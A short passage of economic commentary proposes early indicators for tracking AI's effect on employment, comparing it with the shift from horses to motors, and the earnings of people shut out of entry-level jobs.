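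Indicators for a forecast should come from the stage before the one it predicts. Breeders stopped raising colts long before most farms gave up their horses, and employers can likewise stop hiring beginners long before their total staff falls. F. B. Duncan's condition for diffusion was that makers design the motor and the tool together. The equivalent for AI might be insurers agreeing to cover AI work that nobody has checked, or software firms selling office systems designed to run without a clerk. The share of working hours that AI assists with can be compared each year with the expert panel's forecast of 18% for 2030. For the adjustment period, the figure to watch is what the people who would have taken the missing entry-level jobs earn five years later. That figure isn't available yet for people who finished their education in 2026.
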